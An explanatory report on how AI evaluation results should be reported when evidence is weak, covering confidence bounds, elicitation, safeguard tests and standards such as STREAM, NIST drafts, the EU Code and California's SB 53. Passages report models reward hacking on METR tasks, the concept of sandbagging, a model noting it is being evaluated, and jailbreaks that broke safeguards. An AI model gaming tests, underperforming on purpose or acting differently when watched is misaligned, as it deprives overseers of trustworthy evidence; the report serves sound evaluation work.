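# Reporting AI evaluations when the evidence is insufficient

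## What evaluation reports are for, and how their evidence can fall short

An AI evaluation is a particular test or measurement of an AI model, such as a set of exam questions or a simulated company network that the model has to break into. An assessment is a broader judgement about what the model can do, or how risky it is, based on evaluations and other evidence such as documents and interviews. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines both terms this way in its glossary. Evaluators publish their results to inform people who have decisions to make about the model. Often the tests are too weak to support a firm conclusion, and the evaluator must then choose what to publish.

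### Who publishes results and who acts on them

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A developer usually publishes its results in a model report, often called a system card or model card, when it releases the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Another part covers safeguards (the filters, monitors and other protections around a model).

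Third-party evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, are organisations other than the developer that test a model. The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which holds reports on 78 model releases. Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a ten-member network that includes Kenya, Japan and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Leaderboards rank many models on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one in December for how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Results are spread across many sources, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), whose monitoring tool covers 101,843 results for 5,816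 models, argues that readers cannot reliably compare these sources or identify what a report omits.

Developers are the first to use the evidence from their own evaluations. Many have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Regulators rely on the same kind of evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as a key component of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Purchasers are another audience, and Artificial Analysis built its index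 to help them choose.

These readers need different amounts of proof. A buyer who picks the slightly worse of two chatbots loses little, but a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download often cannot take them back. Whether evidence is sufficient therefore depends on the decision. It is insufficient if it does not support the stated conclusion with the confidence that decision requires, even if the conclusion is true.

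### A capability test and a safeguard test

A capability test measures what a model can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one in which each model started on a machine connected to the simulated network of a fictional research company, without login credentials. The model had to take control of the company's research systems by recovering an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), and AISI had planted no route for it to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe their underlying ability, not the public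 product. The results still led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to advise organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

A safeguard test measures how well the protections hold. Gray Swan attacks models with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round the safeguards, in search of help with chemical weapons. A single attempt broke through 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Those are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, fifty of them at 1.4% would succeed at least once about half the time. (Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure could lie on either side.)

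Tests of what a model knows and tests of what it refuses to answer cannot replace each other. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, points out that a knowledge score alone overstates the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. A refusal rate understates the risk if the few answers the model does give are ones a person could act on.

Whether a test can rule a capability in, by showing that the model has it, or rule it out, by showing that the model lacks it, depends largely on how hard the test is. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. The test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of that skill, so the evaluator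 has to test further. On a hard test such as Zero Energy, success is strong evidence of ability, but failure leaves the question open. The evaluator in the troubleshooting example had also preregistered the cut-off. Preregistration means recording the tests, the analysis and the rule for publication before anyone knows the results, which stops an evaluator from changing the cut-off afterwards.

### How the evidence falls short

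The most obvious way evidence can fall short is that an evaluation has too few tasks. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian ministry ISED, the ministry's AI safety institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so the model's success rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere in that range, and another model that scores 87 may be no better. Too few runs cause a similar problem, because an agent can succeed at a long task once and fail the next time. The confidence interval reflects only chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if the answer key were wrong.

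A test can also be too easy for the model. Once every model scores near the top, the benchmark is saturated and its scores no longer distinguish them. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models have solved it, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168 per solve and GPT-6 Astra at $429. Cost still distinguishes them, but the test can no longer establish an upper limit on either model's capabilities, which AISI thinks likely exceed what it has shown.

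Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out the best performance a model can give. The result depends heavily on the token budget and on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and memory through which the model works. OpenAI reports that on an AISI cyber range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. A score from such a test is a lower bound on ability. In a safeguard test, weak elicitation makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. AISI's experts built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on elicitation because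 the developer listed its techniques without showing that they matched what an attacker would try.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluator Apollo set up a test in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead to unlearning or block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. In 52% of samples, however, its written reasoning contained clear signs that it recognised it was being evaluated, which makes the good result harder to interpret.

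Refusals also lower scores. A model that declines a question about pathogens can get the same zero as a model that does not know the answer. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards. As a remedy, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers publish results from both before and after they add safeguards.

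Some tasks are broken. A missing file or a wrong answer key makes a capable model fail, while a leak in the test environment helps it pass. In Zero Energy, for example, a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first compromising the outer ones, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. AISI disclosed the fault along with the results.

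A model can also earn a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers found some of the successes came from reward hacking, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those runs. A disqualified run is one whose apparent result the evaluator does not accept. METR (2026) detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it considered none of its estimates for the model robust. Contamination also inflates scores, but it is harder to notice. It occurs when the questions or answers were in the model's training data, or when the model could look them up during the test.

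Outside evaluators can test only what the developer lets them reach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving them versions of the model that do not need jailbreaking, along with the means to add tools or retrain the model as a determined attacker might. Access can also come with limits on publication. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

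Finally, the model may have changed since the test. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline, so a safeguard score from before that adjustment would describe a different system. Developers cannot run evaluations constantly, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, so they set a safety buffer, such as a number of months, and choose tests that should give warning while the model is still that far from the threshold.

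### No evidence of danger, and evidence of no danger

Weak elicitation, refusals and missing files all lower a capability score, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. In either case, an evaluator can truthfully write "we found no evidence of danger", even after a cursory search. The result is evidence that the danger is absent only if the test would probably have exposed it.

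How much a clean result should reduce suspicion depends on how often the test detects the capability when it is present. For example, suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and uses a test that never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the test detects the capability 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if the test detects it 30% of the time.

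GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range are evidence that the model could not solve it with the harness and budget that AISI provided. AISI points out that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve results, so the failures do not rule out a skilled attacker solving the range with the same model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* therefore advises policymakers to treat capability results as lower bounds and to keep a safety margin above them.

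### What an evaluator can still do

More testing is the obvious answer to insufficient evidence, but a release date or an expired access agreement may rule it out. The evaluator then has these choices, and can combine them:

- Publish the result with qualifications. AISI did this with Zero Energy: it reported that no human defenders were watching the network, that a fully on-premises network is unusual today, and that the models had started from a better position than intended.
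- Publish an inconclusive finding, a statement that someone ran or attempted a test and that it does not settle the question.
- Withhold the result, with or without a notice that it exists. There can be good reasons. ISED advises evaluators not to publish jailbreak methods or weapons-related test data. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show such details to an independent body and print a statement from it.
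- Carry an earlier assessment forward, using it as the current one without new tests of the present model. This saves effort when little has changed. The assessment becomes stale once it no longer describes the model, the test or the threat.
- Make a precautionary classification, which means treating the model as if it had reached a threshold because the evidence cannot rule that out.

Any of these can be honest, but an evaluator can abuse most of them through selective disclosure, choosing which results to publish based on how they look. (ISED uses the term differently, to mean withholding hazardous details.) For example, a developer that reports only tests run with safeguards on can make its model appear less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

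When a developer withholds a result without saying so, readers cannot tell whether it ran the test. An inconclusive finding, or a notice that a result exists but is not public, at least tells them where the gap is. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by the day of launch. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure at all. The companies may have tested those models privately, so the count is evidence of what they disclosed, not of how many of the 813 models anyone tested or what the tests found.

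## What reporting standards and laws ask for

Most guidance on reporting AI evaluations is voluntary, and much of it covers only one kind of test. A few laws bind the largest developers, but they give more detail about which documents a developer must produce than about how strong the evidence in them must be. The voluntary standards deal more directly with insufficient evidence.

### What the voluntary standards cover

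STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria in its first version. They fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how evaluators built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. McCaslin and colleagues designed the criteria so that developers can follow them and outsiders can grade a report, giving one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. In their view, a report that does not fully satisfy every criterion gives too little information for independent scrutiny. Graders count only what is in the model report, so if a developer uses a public benchmark and leaves out the human scores its creators published, the report does not fully meet the baseline criteria, even though anyone could look the scores up.

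A developer can satisfy STREAM by fully describing a badly flawed test, because the description gives readers what they need to find the flaw. A good grade is therefore not evidence that the tests were good or that the model is safe. STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, so red-teaming and human uplift studies (experiments that measure how much better people do a task with a model's help) would need further criteria.

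NIST, the US government's standards agency, has two relevant documents, both drafts. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The international network of AI institutes still linked to that draft in its guide in July.

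NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), presents a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of AI systems. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation assembles "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever it wants to measure. The abstract includes no rule for what to publish if the data turn out too weak. NIST released the draft in August and took comments until October 6, 2026.

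*Best Practice*, a guide from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It doesn't cover safeguard tests, agentic tests or uplift studies. Interpreting results is "also not in scope", so the guide can help an evaluator produce better evidence but not decide what weak evidence supports.

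Canada's AI safety institute and OpenAI have written broader advice. ISED proposes that every evaluator should at least explain the test's purpose, the method, the model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest, and should disclose more for riskier systems. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance is for outside evaluators of frontier models. It covers tests of capabilities and safeguards, but not tests of misalignment.

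None of this is mandatory, and so far outsiders mostly check compliance by reading the reports. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn standards and frameworks into criteria that third parties can check.

### Deciding beforehand what a score will mean

STREAM's criterion on ruling capabilities in or out applies to each test separately. At a minimum, the developer must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability of concern. If the test is not central to the safety assessment, the developer must state that instead. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, explain the reason for them, and state whether the evaluator chose them before or after the run. The 60% cut-off for laboratory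 troubleshooting in the previous section marks such a range.

A developer can satisfy the minimum by writing that a test cannot settle the question. McCaslin and colleagues do not expect any single test to be decisive, and their reporting template offers both "could" and "could not" as answers. The criterion is useful when evidence is insufficient because a developer has to admit that a test is weak where it reports the score, so readers do not have to infer this from the number of questions.

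A separate criterion requires the developer to state what results would have significantly changed its overall conclusion and, for full credit, whether it had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. In STREAM's invented example, a company tells the British and American institutes in advance that it will move a model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

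The example also shows how a rule can go wrong when evidence is missing. If two of the five tests break, the model moves up a tier only if it meets all three remaining conditions. Each missing test then has the same effect as a reassuring result, though nobody decided that it should. A better rule would specify in advance what happens if a test cannot be run. STREAM does not require this, although it lets developers change an interpretation afterwards if they acknowledge the change.

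The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a stricter form of preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model. Writing a draft that early could force evaluators to decide how to present an inconclusive finding before there is a result to defend. But the network's guide describes this practice only in its glossary, as best practice, and includes no template for the draft reports.

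### Uncertainty and lower bounds

The standards largely agree on reporting statistical uncertainty. STREAM requires a confidence interval or a similar measure, and a report must also give the number of runs to get full credit. ISED asks for confidence intervals in "almost all evaluations", and the network also accepts standard errors.

NIST's draft has a practice on statistical analysis too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the two sources of variation that the draft adds together: a model can answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. The draft also warns that the analysis may not account for the prompt's format or the conditions in the test environment.

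The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, and argue that a single run can badly overestimate or underestimate an agent's performance. Repeated runs can also distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, from one with the same average that fails different tasks each time. The researchers are promoting their own reliability framework and call their findings preliminary, but the argument for repeated runs does not depend on the framework. They suggest that the practice on reporting qualified claims in NIST's draft should also say that a single run does not establish a reliable capability.

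Good practice can also reduce the amount of evidence. The network advises evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, because that would inflate the score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but it says the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages. On a benchmark of 100 questions, this split could leave 25 for the reported result. A model that answered 21 of them correctly would have a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 94%, roughly twice as wide as the interval for 83 out of 100. The network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice for evaluators with little money, who are most likely to end up with too few questions.

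None of these intervals accounts for weak elicitation, on which OpenAI has the most explicit rule. If a model's performance is still improving as its budget grows, the evaluator should describe the score as "performance under that harness and budget, not as a measured capability ceiling". If the score is still rising after the evaluator has pushed elicitation as far as feasible, the report should state that the result is only a lower bound.

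An evaluator comparing two models can give both the same limited budget and report the difference, but estimating what one model can do requires the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use. OpenAI gives the example of its own cyber ranges, where GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that used compaction, which keeps the relevant context during long tasks. A test without compaction would have underestimated the model, though it might still have been a fair comparison with another model. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because an attacker who can afford many attempts may not mind a low success rate.

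OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding product. Still, the lower-bound rule makes it harder for a developer to present its model as safe.

STREAM has no such rule about wording, but meeting its criteria can expose the same problem. For full credit, developers must report limits on time and tokens. They must also report results under other major test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that they ran no such tests. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. If the developer had planned to rule out the capability at any score below 60%, only the standard test would have led it to do so.

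STREAM also requires the developer to predict how much performance might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or over the next 12 to 24 months if it is going to release the weights.

### Gaps, faults and disagreements

STREAM often gives a developer credit for admitting that it did not run a check. A developer without a human baseline can explain why one was not feasible or would not be informative, and offer another comparison. A developer that did not check its automated grader against human graders can explain that too. These explanations show readers which checks are missing, but they also make STREAM easier to satisfy, since a developer can get full marks on some criteria without doing the work.

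Under STREAM, a report must also state whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose over the results, and say so explicitly if there were none. For full credit, the developer must summarise them and explain how it dealt with them. In STREAM's example, three of the eight core members of a safety team object to the risk rating, and an outside panel upholds it by two votes to one. The company keeps the rating but agrees to test the model again sooner and monitor it more closely. A reader of that report would know that the evidence was close to the threshold for a different rating, which would not be clear from the rating alone. However, a developer could easily and falsely report that nobody disagreed, and an outsider would have little means of checking.

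The network's guide gives more practical advice about faults. Evaluators who find one should document it, consider rerunning the affected parts, and record any fix. The guide recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed runs, because an average score does not show whether a model misunderstood the instructions or quietly refused. It also warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, such as one compressed to save money. Evaluators can detect this by comparing a few early results with published scores, and should investigate any large discrepancy. If a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, they should report that alongside the score. The network cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing that it does.

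OpenAI asks evaluators to report, next to the headline score, which apparent successes they disqualified and why, and how much the estimate depends on that judgement. It also asks them to report there how many samples were compromised by refusals.

STREAM still has a gap, because graders apply most of its criteria only to the tests that appear in the report, and a developer loses no points on those criteria for a test it leaves out. A company that ran six tests and reported the four most reassuring could, in principle, score as well as one that reported all six. The criterion on overall conclusions reduces the problem a little, because a developer must briefly describe other important evidence to get full credit. In the example for that criterion, the company mentions 12 internal threat scenarios whose details it considers too hazardous to publish. This tells readers that the tests exist,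 but it depends on the company choosing to mention them.

### Reporting duties in law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the developer ran the tests, elicited the model's capabilities and scored the results. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which prevents the developer from simply picking its most reassuring transcripts.

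Appendix 3 of the Code also requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. A test is internally valid if its result reflects the model and not a flaw in the set-up, so a test with a leaked answer key would fail. A test is externally valid if its results carry over to real conditions, and reproducible if somebody else can repeat it and get the same result.

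The Code requires a developer to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. Weak evidence should therefore lead to a wider margin, but the Code has no separate category for an inconclusive finding. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold, which is close to STREAM's falsification criterion. The Code also provides a way to reuse an earlier model's assessment. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

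California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

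The law does not set a minimum number of runs or require confidence intervals. A developer could satisfy the duty to summarise with a few accurate sentences about a weak test. The law's main protection against overclaiming is a ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. A developer could break that rule by writing that its tests had ruled out a danger when it knew that half of them had failed to run. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so it might not cover a developer that sincerely misread its evidence.

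SB 53 is more precise about redactions. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore be able to see that material was removed, but the rule does not help them find out that a developer never ran a test.

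New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. But developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

### Rules on withholding, reuse and missing results

Evaluators can find plenty of advice on keeping hazardous details private. However, neither ISED nor McCaslin and colleagues list unreliability as a reason to withhold a result, and SB 53 does not list it as a ground for redaction. An evaluator with an unreliable result would therefore have trouble using any of the three to justify withholding it. There is much less guidance on reusing assessments, and only the EU Code provides a way to apply one model's assessment to another.

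| Instrument | When to withhold | When to carry forward | How to mark missing or weak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Sensitive details, if an independent party sees them and provides a statement | Results from an earlier version of the model need an estimate of how its capabilities differ | State that certain checks did not take place, and explain why |
| AI 800-2 draft, by NIST | No separate practice | No separate practice | Report uncertainty and qualify the claims |
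| Guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Test questions or answers, to reduce contamination | No rule | Document faults and consider running the affected parts again |
| Principles by ISED | Hazardous data, attack methods and test sets at risk of contamination | No rule | Describe the limits and unknowns |
| Guidance by OpenAI | Details that raise security or confidentiality concerns | No rule | Count compromised samples, explain disqualified successes and label lower bounds |
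| EU Code of Practice | Sensitive details may stay out of the public summary | Allowed under conditions | No specific label; the safety margin must allow for uncertainty |
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance, with a description of what is missing | No rule | No rule for tests that failed or never ran |

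## Deciding whether the evidence supports a conclusion

An evaluator who checks the evidence in a fixed order is less likely to read a favourable conclusion into it. Before the test, the evaluator writes down the claim and decides which results would rule the capability in or out. Afterwards, the evaluator checks whether there were enough runs (precision), whether the test measures what the claim is about (validity), whether anyone tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance (elicitation), and whether the tests covered all the ways the claim could be false (coverage). A strong result at one step doesn't make up for a failure at another.

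### Stating the claim and the rule

"The model is not dangerous at hacking" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that this version of the model, run without safeguards in a particular harness on a budget of $500 per attempt, takes over a certain kind of network in fewer than 1% of attempts. The percentage should depend on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. For example, 1% is a high rate if the concern is an attacker who can try a hundred times.

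One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but no number of failures can prove that it never will. Anyone who claims to rule out a capability therefore has to state a rate.

STREAM asks developers which scores would be strong evidence either way. For a claim about a rate, they should also state which scores would be inconclusive. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 independent runs and wants 95% confidence. No successes would rule out a rate of 1% or more, and seven or more would show that the rate is above 1%. One to six successes would support neither conclusion, and the plan should say that the evaluator will then publish an inconclusive finding. Otherwise a developer that sees two successes will be tempted to report a rate of 0.7% and call it below the 1% limit, although the true rate could be as high as about 2.1%.

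The plan should also set the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who stops when the results look good, or adds runs after an unwelcome success, will reach their preferred conclusion by chance more often than the stated confidence level implies.

### What zero successes can show

If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, it fails all n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. After n failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). An evaluator who always used this bound would set it below the true success rate at most 5% of the time.

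| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 77% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 36% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 299 | just under 1% | below 0.1% |

For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many runs.

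A model that succeeds one time in eight could still fail twenty times in a row, so twenty straight failures don't establish that a model can't do a task. Showing that the success rate is below 1% takes 299 runs with no successes, or 473 if the evaluator decided in advance to allow one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solve on the Zero Energy range was $168, and at that price 299 runs would cost about $50,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because failed runs often use up their whole budget.

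Many evaluators cannot afford enough runs of a long agentic task to rule out a low success rate. They can still report the bound that their runs support, such as "No successes in 20 runs, so a success rate of up to 13.9% remains possible at 95% confidence." That may be enough if a rate that high would be acceptable. The same data don't support the claim that "the model cannot do this task." The bound also assumes that each run was a fair attempt, so evaluators cannot simply count a crashed run as a failure by the model.

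### When runs are not independent

Evaluators often repeat a small set of tasks, and repeated runs of one task tend to have the same outcome. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks 15 times each and fails all 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be just under 1%. But if the model either always or never solves a given task, the 14 repeats of each task would add no information, and the evaluator would have only 20 observations and a bound of 13.9%.

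In most cases, runs of the same task are partly correlated. A rough correction from survey sampling is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 15 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 37 independent runs, and the bound rises to 7.7%. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to 125, with a bound of 2.4%.

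An evaluator who has seen only failures cannot estimate the correlation between repeated attempts at the same task, because the results don't vary. The estimate has to come from easier tasks or earlier models, which may not behave like the current test. The cautious choice is to count each task once, however many times it was attempted.

Repeated runs are still useful when some succeed, because they show how consistent the model is, as Princeton University researchers argued in their comment to NIST.

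Runs can also fail together because they share a fault. If the harness leaves out a tool that the model needs, 300 failures are evidence about the harness. Correcting for correlation doesn't fix this, and the evaluator has to read the transcripts to find the fault.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on similar questions

Whether the repeats count as evidence also depends on which questions the claim is about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions that could have been written.

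The earlier example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly shows the difference. If the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%, with no statistical uncertainty. The interval of 74% to 89% applies to its generalized accuracy, because another hundred questions of the same kind could have been easier or harder for it.

With n questions and m runs of each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is roughly B/n + W/(nm), where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs of the same question. NIST's draft on benchmark tests adds together these same two sources of variation. Only the second term matters for benchmark accuracy, so an evaluator can make that estimate as precise as they like by running the same questions more times. More runs don't reduce the first term, so at some point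 only adding questions makes the estimate of generalized accuracy much more precise.

*New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, describes what happens when evaluators confuse benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy. The usual method takes the average score and divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The opposite mistake, calculating a narrow interval for the fixed benchmark and then writing about the capability in general, is worse for safety claims. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then say that one model did better on this set of questions, but not that it is better at questions of this kind.

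Keller and colleagues also test the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method widely used in other fields, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), equal ability minus difficulty, and the analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. The GLMM gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from the simpler methods for 22 language models on three benchmarks, but with narrower intervals. This added precision depends on further assumptions about the data, so an evaluator who uses a GLMM to get under a threshold should show that those assumptions hold.

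The method also helps an evaluator decide whether to spend money on more questions or more runs. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The first set has word problems about small tables. The models answered each of these questions fairly consistently, but their results varied more between questions. The second set asks whether arguments are logically valid, and the models were less consistent on the same question. Extra questions would help more with the first set, and extra runs with the second.

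For a dangerous capability, generalized accuracy is usually the more relevant quantity, since an attacker isn't restricted to the evaluator's questions. But "similar questions" is loosely defined, because experts write most benchmarks by hand rather than drawing questions at random from a larger set. An interval for generalized accuracy therefore describes an imagined population of questions like those in the benchmark, which may not resemble a real attack.

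### Checks that a confidence interval leaves out

Validity depends partly on finding mistakes in the evaluation. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, the agents' predictions of their own success scored better in almost every case. The agents had been right on some tasks where the answer key was wrong, so the benchmark had made them seem overconfident. The researchers also found that some agents handled failed software connections but made errors when the request was reworded. An evaluator who tries only one wording cannot tell whether a failure reflects the model's ability or the phrasing.

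Elicitation can change a result much more than random variation does. In a 2024 entry in its policy log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some evaluations of its models had not used basic elicitation techniques. One omitted technique was best-of-N, in which the evaluator collects several answers and keeps the best. If a model answers correctly 20% of the time, at least one of ten independent answers will be correct 89% of the time, though this helps an attacker only if they can recognise the correct answer. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

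Coverage is the hardest check to finish, because nobody can list every route to harm. An evaluator can at least compare the claim's wording with the list of tests. If a developer tests a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology and finds it weak in both, those results don't yet support a claim about weapons in general. If the developer uses one field as a proxy for the others, it needs to argue that danger would show up in that field first.

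### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

Evidence about biological risk comes mostly from written questions, which don't test the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77 people). Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

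The researchers registered the trial before the participants started, and registered the statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. They changed some criteria, including the threshold for success in virus production, which they lowered after the study ended but before unblinding. They disclosed this change, and they could not have deliberately favoured either group because they did not yet know who was in which.

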